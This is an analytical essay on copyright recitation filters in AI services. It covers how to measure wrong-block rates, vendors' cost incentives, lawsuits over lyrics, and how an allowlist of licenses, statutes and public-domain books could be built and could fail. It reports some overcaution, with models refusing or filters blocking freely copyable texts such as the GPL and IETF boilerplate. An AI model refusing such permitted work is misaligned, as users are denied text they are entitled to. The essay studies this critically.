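In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied how AI search services read web pages. To find out which version of a page a service had seen, they asked it to quote the words that followed a certain line. They kept these quotations to 12 words, partly because Google documents its RECITATION stop and partly because an OpenAI model had declined a request with the message "I can't reproduce more than 25 words verbatim from a non-lyrical source". They found no OpenAI document that states this 25-word limit.

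This was a written refusal, and the researchers did not count how often it happened. Most of the pages were ordinary websites, where a quotation limit makes some sense. But a limit that only counts words would also rule out the fixed paragraph of about 45 words that the IETF asks authors to copy.

The only published count of filter errors comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares different ways of running AI agents on GAIA, a set of research questions with short answers. The logs contain 28 copies of Anthropic's error "Output blocked by content filtering policy", 23 of them from one question that asks for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson song.

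The answer is a single word, which nobody owns, but a model looking for it may well write out the lyrics first. In several runs the filter blocked the model's first reply, before it had used any tool, so any lyrics it wrote would have come from memory. The 28 errors came from 21 attempts. Fifteen ended in the block, four succeeded when the researchers reran them, and two ended in a different error. These are not wrong blocks as defined here, because the lyrics are protected, but they show that the filter can stop a lawful task and that the same question can fail on one try and succeed on the next.

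### A test that would supply the rate

An outsider could get a first estimate of the wrong-block rate by testing forty texts: ten software licenses, ten US statutes and federal documents, ten passages from Bible translations that are free in the United States, and ten poems or chapters from before 1900. Each group should mix short and long texts, because the June 2026 test of 13 licenses could not separate the effect of length from that of license type. The tester should leave out texts of doubtful copyright status, such as ASTM's standards.

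Ten newly written passages would serve as controls. They can't be in any match index, so if a service fails to repeat them, the cause must be their length or some other rule.

The tester would request each of the 40 texts in two ways. One request would name the text and edition, so the model has to write it from memory. The other would include the whole text and ask the model to repeat it, which rules out poor memory as the reason for a failure. Both are necessary because a filter that exempts supplied text could allow the second request and still block a developer who asks for a new LICENSE file.

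Each request needs repeating. If a filter blocks a text with probability *p* on each try, the chance that *n* tries in a row get through is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest block rate that is still plausible after *n* clean tries:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a text gets through three tries without being blocked, its block rate could still be as high as 63 percent. That limit falls to 14 percent after 20 tries and 3 percent after 100. Twenty is a reasonable compromise, because the number of texts soon matters more than the number of tries per text. If the filter always blocks some texts and never blocks others, a result of 50 percent from 40 texts could be off by about 15 percentage points, however often the tester repeats each one.

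The tries should also be spread over several days. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a safety filter at Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, that blocked ten identical requests in a row after letting the same prompt through twice. To find the passages that set off the filter, the researchers repeatedly halved a batch of 1,024 documents. They trusted a single block but required three passes in a row. That rule works well for finding the sentence in a license that causes a block, but it would exaggerate the block rate, which has to count every try equally.

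Separating filter blocks from model refusals mostly means reading the code that comes back with each answer.

| What comes back | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Gemini's RECITATION code, Azure's "content_filter" with an entry for protected text or code, or Anthropic's "Output blocked by content filtering policy" | Filter block |
| A normal ending and a sentence declining to give the text | Model refusal |
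| A normal ending, but with words changed, left out or summarized | Altered text |
| The code for maximum length | No result; raise the limit and try again |
| An error about safety, overload or too many requests | Separate category |

Another reason for the controls is that Anthropic's error can have causes other than copying. Software that searches for stock phrases is a poor substitute for reading the answers. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. In a test this small, a person could read every answer that isn't an exact copy.

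The results should include both the filter's wrong-block rate and the share of requests that fail for either reason, refusal or blocking. Suppose that in 20 requests for the Apache license, the model refuses 8 times, the filter blocks 6 answers and the other 6 arrive intact. The filter blocked 6 of the 12 answers that reached it, so its wrong-block rate is 50 percent. The user didn't get the license in 14 of the 20 requests, or 70 percent.

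With the controls, the test comes to 1,800 requests per model. If the texts average 2,000 tokens, the model would write about 3.6 million tokens, roughly a fifth of what Dai and colleagues used for one round of their Wikipedia pages. Each round cost them about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, at the discounted rate for jobs that can wait. At those prices the test would cost between $10 and $40 per model, or perhaps twice that without the discount. A vendor could run it for less, since its logs already record every block.

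### When blocking is the cheaper mistake

A company that cared only about its own costs could have good reason to accept many wrong blocks. The following figures are an illustration and do not estimate any vendor's real costs. Suppose that a wrong block costs the vendor $1 in annoyed customers and that letting an infringing output through costs it $1,000. Let *q* be the chance that the matched text is protected and that the output would infringe. On average, blocking costs (1 − *q*) × $1 and letting the text through costs *q* × $1,000. Blocking is cheaper when

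*q* > 1/(1 + 1,000) ≈ 0.1 percent

A vendor that knows only that a text matches something would therefore block it even if 99 out of 100 matches were free to copy. Blocking all 100 would cost the vendor $99 for the wrong blocks and avoid a $1,000 loss.

The result depends heavily on the two costs:

| Cost of a wrong block | Cost of an infringing output | Blocking is cheaper if the chance of infringement exceeds |
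|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000 | 0.1 percent |
| $10 | $1,000 | 1 percent |
| $1 | $15 | 6 percent |
| $10 | $15 | 40 percent |

The $15 is what an infringing output would cost on average if one in 10,000 led to an award of $150,000, the most a US court can award per work in statutory damages. Copyright owners can choose these damages instead of proving what they lost, but normally only if they registered the work before the infringement began. The usual range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and a court can go up to $150,000 only if the infringement was willful.

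Courts award these damages per work, not per copy. If a chatbot gives the same song to a thousand users, the publisher can collect only one award. A vendor's risk therefore grows with the number of different works that get through, so an index covering millions of works is a natural defense. The illustration's fixed cost per output is also too simple for this reason.

### What the music publishers' lawsuits add

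Some of the most direct legal pressure on AI outputs has been over song lyrics. In 2023 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic (*Concord v. Anthropic*). In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement on the guardrails that keep Claude from reproducing lyrics. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic has to investigate and respond, but the agreement gives no role to users whose public-domain songs are blocked.

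The agreement left the main dispute open. In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Statutory damages on 499 works could range from about $374,000 to $75 million. Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use and that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). If Lee accepts the second argument, infringing outputs, and therefore a looser filter, will cost Anthropic much less.

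The judge called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing, apparently in late October 2026, and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*. Both sides' requests still appear to be pending.

A second suit involves far more money. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs, apparently in early November 2026, but allowed them to amend the complaint. This seems to be the $3 billion suit described in Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. That sum equals $150,000 for each of 20,000 works.

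A filter can also help a company defend its training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use. He noted that the authors did not claim that any infringing copy had reached users, and that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to prevent this. He wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Anthropic later settled the remaining claims, over pirated copies it had kept, for $1.5 billion. For a company in that position, a filter protects against much more than liability for one output, and Alsup's reasoning gave Anthropic no cause to worry about blocking too much.

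German courts have been harder on AI companies. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing memorized lyrics in its models and by outputting them. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because simple prompts were enough to produce them. Anthropic is arguing the opposite in California. OpenAI's appeal was still under way at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a German news report.

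The same court ruled largely for GEMA again that month, against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to a law firm's summary quoted in The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court found infringement in the training, the model's memorized copies, the offering of the model to the public and the outputs. This judgment isn't final either. If both rulings stand, a filter would protect a company from only part of its liability in Germany, because the memorized copies would infringe even if no user ever saw them.

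None of these cases concerns a text that anyone may copy, so they explain why vendors filter at all better than they explain why filters block the GPL. Dai and colleagues connect refusals based on legal risk with "collateral censorship", in which a company that carries other people's speech suppresses lawful material to avoid liability. The company bears the full loss if it lets unlawful material through, but only a small part of the loss if it blocks lawful material.

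### Indemnities that depend on the filter

Contracts give customers the same incentive through indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. According to Microsoft's *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, GitHub takes legal responsibility for Copilot's suggestions to companies on the Business and Enterprise plans only if they set matching public code to "Block". In its own announcement, GitHub also offers cover to business customers who allow matches, but a company lawyer who has read both will probably still choose "Block", because proving that the setting was on is simpler than proving compliance with every cited license.

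Likewise, Microsoft promises to defend Azure OpenAI customers only if their text-writing applications use the protected-material filter. The employer or the application's maker gets the legal protection, while the developer or reader who needed the text loses time and often can't change the setting.

### Costs that the vendor does not count

The $1 in the illustration covers only what a wrong block costs the vendor. If a developer who earns $60 an hour spends ten minutes working out why an assistant won't write a license, the block has cost $10. At $10 instead of $1, blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of infringement exceeds 1 percent. The cost can be much higher if the user ends up with an altered statute or the wrong license, or if a block stops an agent halfway through a long job.

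Wrong blocks hurt a vendor when users complain in public or switch to a competitor. But a blocked user may not know which company caused the block, as the complaint to Cursor showed, and users can't compare vendors' wrong-block rates before choosing one.

The argument for blocking also assumes that the company doesn't know whether the matched text is free to copy, but many free texts, such as the GPL, are easy to identify. If a verbatim copy of the GPL has a one-in-a-million chance of infringing, letting it through costs a tenth of a cent on average under the original assumptions, while blocking it costs about $1. Even a company that cares only about its own costs should let the GPL through, as long as recognizing it costs less than the blocks do.

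The margin can be much thinner for older books. Many American books have lost their copyright because nobody renewed it, and *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes an effort to find them by having a language model read old copyright records. It estimates that mistakes in titles and registration numbers would cause 0.09 percent of works, or about 380 out of 424,059, to be wrongly listed as public domain. If a wrong block costs $1 and a wrong release costs $1,000, allowing a book from such a list would cost 90 cents on average and save about $1. The estimate assumes that the two kinds of mistake are independent and leaves out other errors, so the true rate could easily exceed 0.1 percent, the point above which blocking is cheaper. If a wrong block costs $10, that point rises to 1 percent.

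## How would an allowlist be built, and what could it cover?

To let the GPL through, a filter needs an allowlist, a collection of texts that anyone may copy, in addition to its match index. When the filter finds a match, it would look up the matching windows in the allowlist before blocking anything. The standard software licenses would fit in about 27 megabytes, and free software for recognizing them already exists. Laws are fairly easy to add because official sources provide them, and many old books are too because they have been carefully proofread. The largest collections of free text are much harder to use, because their indexes would fill terabytes and many of the texts come with conditions or contain scanning errors.

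### Building the list

The vendor first chooses its sources, and a text qualifies if anyone may copy it word for word. Existing databases often use other criteria. *ScanCode LicenseDB* (2026) describes a public database of 2,470 licenses built by AboutCode, a group that makes free software for checking licenses. The database accepts any license with "a text and a usage in existing code", so it lists the AGPL alongside WinZip's user agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms of service. A vendor that loaded the whole database into its allowlist would exempt contracts whose owners might not allow copying.

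The database sorts licenses into categories such as Permissive, Copyleft and Commercial, so a vendor could leave some categories out of its allowlist. But the categories describe what people may do with the software, not with the license text. AboutCode's *LicenseDB overview* warns that some license texts, including the GPL, have terms of their own. Most open-source licenses require people to include a copy of the license with the software, so they must also permit that copying.

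Some people want clearer permission than that. The free operating system Debian distributes a programming library that can include the full text of every license on a standard list. Delpeuch's *02_remove_text_feature.diff* removed that option from Debian's copy because the texts' "copyright status is unclear". Debian normally requires the right to modify what it distributes, and the GPL does not allow changes to its own text, but an allowlist needs only the right to copy.

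Next, the vendor records where each text came from, which version it is and why anyone may copy it. Three entries might look like this:

| | GPL, version 3 | King James Bible | A recent UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the copy | Standard license list, with its version number | The library that supplied the file | legislation.gov.uk |
| Version | June 2007 | The edition | The wording on a stated date |
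| Why anyone may copy it | The owner permits it | Public domain | Open Government Licence |
| Where | Everywhere | Outside the UK | Everywhere |
| Condition | No changes | None | Acknowledge the source |

The record should also include a hash of the original file, so that anyone can check later that the copy is unaltered. *SPDX License List Data*, the notes to the small programming package spdx_expression, lists a hash for each of the two official files it relies on.

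The vendor then normalizes each text, cuts it into windows and hashes each window. It must normalize the text exactly as it did for the match index, or the same passage will produce different hashes in the allowlist and the index.

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project that maintains the standard list of licenses, publishes guidelines on which differences to ignore when comparing licenses. Spacing, capital letters, bullets and the style of quotation marks don't count. Neither do the symbols that programmers put at the start of each line when they paste a license into a code file. Software that compares licenses should also skip the title, the copyright notice and any instructions that follow the terms. Punctuation counts because it can change the meaning of a sentence, and the order of the paragraphs counts too.

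The filter first checks an answer against the match index. Most text matches nothing, so the filter never looks it up in the allowlist. If an assistant writes out the MIT license, all 921 of its windows match, and the filter looks up each one in the allowlist. Those lookups would take about 5 milliseconds at the speed Ippolito and colleagues measured on one processor core.

The vendor also has to keep the list current. It can add a text to a Bloom filter at any time but can't remove one, because other texts may depend on the same bits. To remove a mistaken entry, the vendor has to rebuild the filter, which is quick for a list of licenses but slow for a library.

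### When only part of the output is allowed

An answer can contain both free and protected text. Suppose an assistant writes a file containing the MIT license, at 1,070 characters, followed by a 600-character paragraph from a recent news article. With windows of 150 characters, the file breaks down as follows:

| Windows | Number | In the match index | In the allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the license | 921 | Yes | Yes |
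| Across the join | 149 | No | No |
| Inside the news paragraph | 451 | Yes | No |

The windows that span the join between the two texts match nothing, because nobody has put these texts next to each other before. That leaves 1,372 matched windows, and the allowlist contains 921 of them, or 67 percent.

The vendor could pass the file if any matched window is allowed, if most are, or only if all of them are. The first two rules let the news paragraph through, and only the third stops it. The rules also differ in how much protected text a user could get by asking for a license first:

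| Rule | This file | Most protected text after the MIT license | Most protected text after the GPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any window allowed | Passes | No limit | No limit |
| More than half allowed | Passes | 1,069 characters | About 35,100 characters |
| At least 90 percent allowed | Blocked | 251 characters | About 4,000 characters |
| Every window allowed | Blocked | 149 characters | 149 characters |

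Under a majority rule, an output containing the GPL could also include a short story of nearly 6,000 words and still pass the filter. Raising the threshold to 90 percent still leaves room for most song lyrics, because any percentage allows more protected text as the license gets longer. Under the strict rule, the limit on protected text is always one character less than a window, which the filter would let through anyway.

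The strict rule also works better when an application streams its answer. The filter can stop the text at the first matched window that isn't on the list, so the user in this example would receive the license and little or none of the news paragraph. Under the majority rule, the allowlisted share can change until the answer ends. Here it is 100 percent when the license ends and falls to half only after the application has displayed more than 1,000 characters of protected text.

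Under the strict rule, one unlisted phrase is enough to cause a wrong block. For example, Microsoft puts the line "Copyright (c) Microsoft Corporation." near the top of the MIT license in many of its public projects. The match index would contain windows with that line, but an allowlist made from the standard text of the license would not. About 50 windows would fail, and the filter would withhold the license. An unknown developer's name would not cause a block, because the windows containing it match nothing in the index.

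The filter can handle the leftover windows by comparing the output directly with the license and skipping the copyright notice, as SPDX recommends, but it needs a limit on how much it skips. SPDX's templates mark where a name may vary and give a pattern for the text allowed there. One example in the guidelines accepts up to 200 characters after the word "copyright". Another, for an organization's name in a license clause, accepts text of any length, so a filter that skipped everything matching it would let through a whole chapter put where the name belongs.

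ScanCode, the AboutCode program behind the license database, does this kind of detailed matching. It searches for about 2,100 full licenses and 32,000 shorter notices and variants, according to AboutCode's *FAQs*. The program compares words and reports exactly where in a file each license appears. In one example, it is given a line containing praise for a piece of software, a mention of the GPL and an email address for support. It picks out the four words "Licensed under the GPL" and reports 100 percent coverage.

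A filter that relied on that percentage would make mistakes, because it measures how much of the license appears in the file. A complete GPL followed by a complete novel would also score 100 percent. For some licenses, the database sets a minimum coverage so that the program doesn't identify them from a fragment. An allowlist needs the share of the output's matches that the license accounts for, which a filter could calculate using the positions ScanCode records.

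### How much memory it takes

A Bloom filter with one false hit in a million takes 3.6 bytes per window. Nearly every character of a text starts a new window, so the index takes about 3.6 bytes per character and is larger than the text.

As a first estimate, 700 licenses of 10,000 characters each contain about 7 million windows, which take up 25 megabytes. Current figures barely change this. Version 3.28.0 of the SPDX list, from February 2026, has 727 licenses and 84 exceptions, which are short clauses that modify a license. Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) retrieved 747 licenses from SPDX for *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, a study of how licenses compare. *LiSum* (2023), a paper on a tool for summarizing licenses, reports that popular licenses average 1,560 words, or about 10,000 characters.

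Popular licenses may be longer than most. Debian's *spdx-licenses* package contains most of the texts from version 3.8 of the list, from 2020, and takes up 3,022 kilobytes. If that version had about 400 licenses, they averaged roughly 7,500 characters.

| Licenses | Number | Characters each | Windows | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 700 | 10,000 | 7.0 million | 25 MB |
| SPDX, February 2026 | 727 | 10,000 | 7.3 million | 26 MB |
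| SPDX, as counted by Oderinwale and colleagues | 747 | 10,000 | 7.5 million | 27 MB |
| The same, with Debian's shorter average | 747 | 7,500 | 5.6 million | 20 MB |
| ScanCode's database, January 2026 | 2,470 | 10,000 | 24.7 million | 89 MB |

Memory use is no reason to leave licenses out of an allowlist. Even the 89 megabytes for ScanCode's database is about one-eighteenth the size of the smaller index that Ippolito and colleagues built for the Pile.

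The strict rule, which requires every matched window to pass, could use an allowlist that takes up less space and makes more false hits. At a false-hit rate of 1 percent, the SPDX list would need just 9 megabytes. Each false hit lets a protected window pass, but a copied passage of 160 characters has 11 windows. The chance that all 11 pass by accident is about one in 10²², if the hits are independent. Only passages barely longer than one window would carry a real risk.

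For very large collections, the vendor could store only every 150th window and still check every window of the output. Any copied passage of at least 299 characters would contain one of the stored windows in full. The software could use that window to find the original document, then compare the rest directly. The list of windows would be 150 times shorter, but the vendor would also have to store the documents.

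### Licenses

An allowlist made from the SPDX list would cover all 13 licenses in the June 2026 test of Claude, including the three involved in the complaints about Claude Code and Cursor. It would not prevent model refusals.

A much shorter list would meet most of the demand. Oderinwale and colleagues looked at 637,980 AI models with a stated license on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that 11 licenses accounted for 90 percent of the choices.

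The rest are many rare variants. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues, 2023) contains every file with a typical license file name from the largest public archive of open-source code, a total of 6.9 million different files. Many of these must differ only in a name, a date or the line breaks, so matching guidelines are more useful than a list of every known copy. SPDX's entries are templates, and Fedora's *SPDX License Expressions*, written for people who package software for that operating system, explains that several real texts can match the same template.

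Other variants are new licenses. *LiSum* cites a study of 1,846 projects that found 5,777 different licenses, about a quarter of them custom-made. A closed list will miss most of the custom ones. The effect is limited because a model is unlikely to have memorized a license that only one project uses, and a developer who wants to reuse that license will probably paste it in.

SPDX adds licenses slowly. Piwheels' *spdx-license-list* shows that a Python package that follows the list had nine versions between December 2022 and July 2025, or about one every four months. GitLab's *Update SPDX to 3.26.0* records 21 new licenses from two updates in 2024. One is X11-swapped, which is the X11 license with its last paragraphs in the opposite order. SPDX lists it separately because its guidelines treat paragraph order as significant. An allowlist of windows from the ordinary X11 license would already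 match nearly all of it, missing only the windows that cross between the moved paragraphs.

ScanCode's database changes more often. AboutCode checks for additions every day and publishes any it finds.

A vendor wouldn't have to write much of this software. *spdx 0.13.5*, the library from which Debian removed the license texts, can supply the full text of each SPDX license and check whether a passage might be one of them. The game studio Embark releases it under Apache 2.0.

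The same method would work for other short texts that people have to copy exactly. For example, the two versions of the paragraph that the IETF asks authors to include have fewer than 300 windows in total and would add about a kilobyte to the allowlist.

### Laws and court opinions

The best source for US federal statutes is the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, the part of the House of Representatives that compiles the US Code. It publishes the whole code for download and updates it as Congress passes new laws. The editorial notes are also safe to include because federal employees write them. The code has more than 20 million words, or roughly 140 million characters, so its index would take about half a gigabyte.

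The UK's National Archives publishes British legislation at legislation.gov.uk, including in machine-readable form. Pages carry a warning when the editors have not yet applied an amendment. Germany's justice ministry offers nearly all federal law for download. American state law takes more work because each state publishes its own code, some through private publishers whose notes the vendor would have to remove.

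Court opinions also come with publishers' notes that may be copyrighted. Harvard Law School's library has scanned about 6.7 million American opinions and released them for free in its Caselaw Access Project. It left out the publishers' headnotes from volumes still under copyright. A vendor could therefore add the opinions to an allowlist without exempting headnotes like those ROSS copied from Westlaw.

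Frequent amendments to laws matter less for an allowlist than for a reader. A repealed statute is as free to copy as the law that replaced it, so the vendor can keep every old version on the list. If the vendor is late in adding a new law, the worst result is that the filter wrongly blocks it, and only once the new text is in the match index. GitHub refreshes its index every few months, so the vendor has some time. But the filter would also pass an exact copy of a statute that Congress repealed ten years ago. A vendor that records versions could at least tell the user which one the output matches.

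For British Acts, the filter would also have to signal the application to add the required acknowledgment, much as GitHub's "Allow" setting already attaches a source to a match.

### Old books

Project Gutenberg offers more than 75,000 e-books. Volunteers check the copyright status of each one under US law and proofread much of the text by hand. At around 400,000 characters per book, the collection has about 30 billion characters, and a full index would take about 110 gigabytes. The vendor would have to exclude the few books that are under copyright and appear with the owner's permission. It would also need separate evidence that the books may be copied in other countries, where copyright often depends on when the author died.

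Library records can supply some of that evidence. HathiTrust, a digital library run by a group of universities, holds more than 18 million scanned volumes and gives each a code for its copyright status and another for the reason for that status. One code marks books that are in the public domain only for readers in the United States. A filter could use it to allow a book for a user in the United States and check further for one in Germany.

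A second problem with scanned books is that the text contains errors. A single misread letter changes every window that contains it, up to 150 of them. If a scan has one wrong character in every thousand, about 14 percent of its windows in the allowlist would be wrong. Under the strict rule, a 1,000-character passage that the model recites correctly would get through only if the scan of that passage had no errors, which would happen about 37 percent of the time. A proofread copy of a famous novel is therefore more useful to an allowlist than many uncorrected scans, even if the library's copyright records are excellent.

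### Open collections

Researchers have assembled large collections of free text for training language models. The Common Pile, released in 2025 by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and its partners, has eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including government documents, research papers, old books and code. Its creators accepted only works in the public domain or under licenses that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. Common Corpus, led by the French company Pleias, has about two trillion tokens in many languages. Old books and newspapers make up its largest part, so scanning errors are a particular concern.

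A full index of either collection would take about 29 terabytes, at 3.6 bytes per character. Storing only every 150th window of the Common Pile would still require about 53 billion entries, plus the text itself.

License conditions are a bigger obstacle than memory. Many works in these collections are under Creative Commons licenses that require credit to the author, and most of the code is under licenses that require a notice. To reproduce a function from an MIT-licensed project, the assistant would have to include the author's copyright notice and the license text, so the license text would need to be on the allowlist first.

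Far more open-source code may soon have labels. NLnet's *Massive FOSS scan* describes a project, funded by a Dutch foundation since June 2024, to run ScanCode on more than 20 billion source files from 327 million projects. Storing one hash per file would take about 72 gigabytes, at 28.8 bits per hash. However, these hashes would match only complete files, and coding assistants mostly write fragments.

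The table compares the main sources. The sizes for laws, books and open collections are rough, and labels can be wrong in any of them.

| Source | Size | Full index | Updates | Quality of provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX license list | 747 licenses | 27 MB | About every four months until mid-2025 | High for the wording; permission to copy the license text needs a check |
| ScanCode's database | 2,470 licenses, plus notices | 89 MB without the notices | Daily, if anything changes | High for the wording, but includes commercial terms |
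| US Code | About 140 million characters | 0.5 GB | As Congress passes laws | Very high; official text |
| legislation.gov.uk | Tens of thousands of Acts and regulations | Not estimated | Frequent | Very high; requires acknowledgment |
| Project Gutenberg | Over 75,000 books | About 110 GB | Frequent | High for the US, limited elsewhere |
| Common Pile | 8 TB | About 29 TB | Fixed version from 2025 | Varies among 30 sources; many works require credit |
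| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion tokens | About 29 TB | Occasional versions | Varies by source; many scanned texts |

A vendor could reasonably start with the SPDX list and the US Code, which together take up about half a gigabyte. It could then add Project Gutenberg, starting with the most popular books, because models are most likely to recite text that is repeated often in their training data. The open collections would mostly add texts that few people ask for word for word.

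### What vendors exempt today

Of the four vendors compared earlier, none documents an exemption for software licenses, and only Microsoft documents one for public-domain text. In the May 2025 version of its additional terms for the Gemini API, reproduced in AboutCode's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service 2025*, Google warns developers that the law may require them to pass on attribution, but it names no exemption for licenses or public-domain text.

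A vendor may have an allowlist without documenting it. That would be one explanation for Claude's success with the five short licenses in the June test.

GitHub already identifies licenses to show visitors which one a project uses. It runs a free program called Licensee, which compares the project's LICENSE file with a short list of known licenses. In its explanation of Copilot's "Block" setting, GitHub does not mention using that list to let license texts through.

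## What could an allowlist let through by mistake?

An allowlist would prevent many wrong blocks, but it could also let through text that people aren't allowed to copy. If a protected novel gets onto the list, the filter will pass it every time a model reproduces it. Requiring every matched window to be on the list wouldn't prevent this, because all of the novel's windows would be on the list too.

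A mistaken allowlist entry does harm only if the model has memorized the text and someone asks for it. Most texts appear too rarely in training data for the model to memorize them. The main danger is popular songs and novels, which people repost widely, often without permission.

### False labels

An allowlist built from other people's license labels repeats any mistakes in those labels. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe a common mistake called license laundering, in which someone, typically not the copyright holder, redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect license.

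An allowlist that accepted every dataset labeled MIT would have cleared Books3, a dataset of about 197,000 books from the pirate library Bibliotik. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_books3* lists its license as MIT, and the sample entry is a Lego Ninjago children's book. A Danish rights holders' group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026).

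Wrong license labels were common when *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models. The audit looked for the license that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the label on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and data. Each site gave no license for about 70 percent of the datasets. The labels were too permissive for 29 percent of the datasets on GitHub, 27 percent on Hugging Face and 16 percent on Papers with Code.

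Those three percentages include datasets that had no label on the site but whose creators had restricted their use. A careful allowlist would leave out anything without a label, so a better guide is how often a label permitting commercial use was wrong. The audit's counts make it possible to work that out:

| Site | Labeled for commercial use | Auditors agreed | Auditors found no license for the data | Creators allowed only noncommercial or academic use | Labels without support |
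|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 349 | 112 | 58 | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 176 | 164 | 122 | 62% |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 313 | 31 | 7 | 11% |

Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the license on a project's code for a license on its data. The true error rates may be higher, because the auditors generally accepted creators' claims that they owned what they were licensing.

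The problem has continued. Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. In 62.3 percent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared license. When the dataset had no declared license, the model had a definite license label 88.8 percent of the time. Share-alike terms, which require adaptations to carry the same license, reached the application in 4.7 percent of the chains that began with them, compared with 95.1 percent for permissive terms.

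A changed label in these chains is not always a breach, because it is unsettled whether a model must carry the license of its training data. The study also covers only models that declare their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face. But it suggests that labels tend to become more permissive as people repackage each other's work, so an allowlist that relies on labels could let through work whose original license was stricter.

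The best remedy is to accept a license only from the copyright owner. Kandpal and colleagues tried to do this for the Common Pile, so they left out OpenAlex, a catalog of research papers, and a copy of discussions from the site Hacker News. They also warn that a license on a collection may not cover the documents in it. For example, FineWeb, a large set of web pages, has an open license that covers only the compilation, and the people who wrote the pages keep their copyrights.

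For web pages, Kandpal and colleagues first used software to search for Creative Commons markers. The software also picked up pages where the marker applied only to a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where everything had a Creative Commons license. They say the collection may still contain some laundered text, meaning text that someone put under an open license without having the right to. Common Corpus would be harder to use safely, because it includes material from OpenAlex and doesn't keep full license information for every document.

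### Protected text inside free documents

A correct label on a document may not apply to everything in it. Anyone may copy the Supreme Court's opinion in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), which concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman." But its two appendices print the full lyrics of both songs, and the music publisher Acuff-Rose had registered the copyright in the original.

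If a vendor allowlisted a whole court opinion that reprints a song's lyrics, the lyrics would be allowed too. A user could then ask for the song alone and receive it without the legal discussion that justified printing it.

Volunteers debated the same problem in Wikimedia Commons' *Deletion requests/File:Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music.pdf* (2022). The uploader argued that the opinion's appendices were free as part of a government work. Others answered that a court doesn't become the author of a song by printing it. If it did, a songwriter could lose the copyright by suing for infringement.

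One volunteer proposed a compromise in which people could copy the opinion with its appendices but not extract the lyrics. Another, Xover, objected that readers don't keep texts together. Wikisource, a free library run by the same foundation, might put an appendix on a separate page, and someone could collect such pages into a songbook. Xover's objection applies even more strongly to a recitation filter, which cuts every document into windows and doesn't check whether the rest of the document is present.

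The English Wikisource deleted its copy of the *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* opinion, but Wikimedia Commons still had *File:Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music.pdf* in September 2024 and labeled it public domain. A vendor that relied on that label would have put the lyrics of "Oh, Pretty Woman" on its allowlist along with the opinion.

Xover suggested removing the appendices, which would also work for an allowlist. The filter might then stop a complete copy of the opinion when it reached the lyrics, but the user would already have the court's reasoning. The vendor could find other opinions with this problem by comparing each one with a collection of protected lyrics and books. It could ignore quotations shorter than one window, because every window that overlapped them would also contain some of the court's own words.

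Other official publications have the same problem. In the Commons debate, Xover mentions that Senator Ted Cruz read all of Dr. Seuss's *Green Eggs and Ham* into the Congressional Record. Kandpal and colleagues warn that US government documents in the Common Pile may quote books still under copyright. An openly licensed textbook can also include text that its license doesn't cover. One online casebook that reprints the *Campbell* opinion has a Creative Commons license, but its notice excludes any excerpts from the American Law Institute's legal guides, which the casebook uses by permission.

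An allowlist could also let through publishers' headnotes by mistake. The law on them may still change, since ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to reconsider the ruling that training on Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. But a fair use win for ROSS wouldn't put the headnotes in the public domain, so they should stay off the list.

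### Books that are free in only some countries

In the United States, copyright has expired for works published before 1931 (Russell, 2026, *Welcome to 1930!*). The cutoff moves forward one year each January 1, so it will be 1932 in 2027. Films and music are included, and those from 1930 entered the public domain in 2026 (Tucker, 2025, *Lifecycle of Copyright*).

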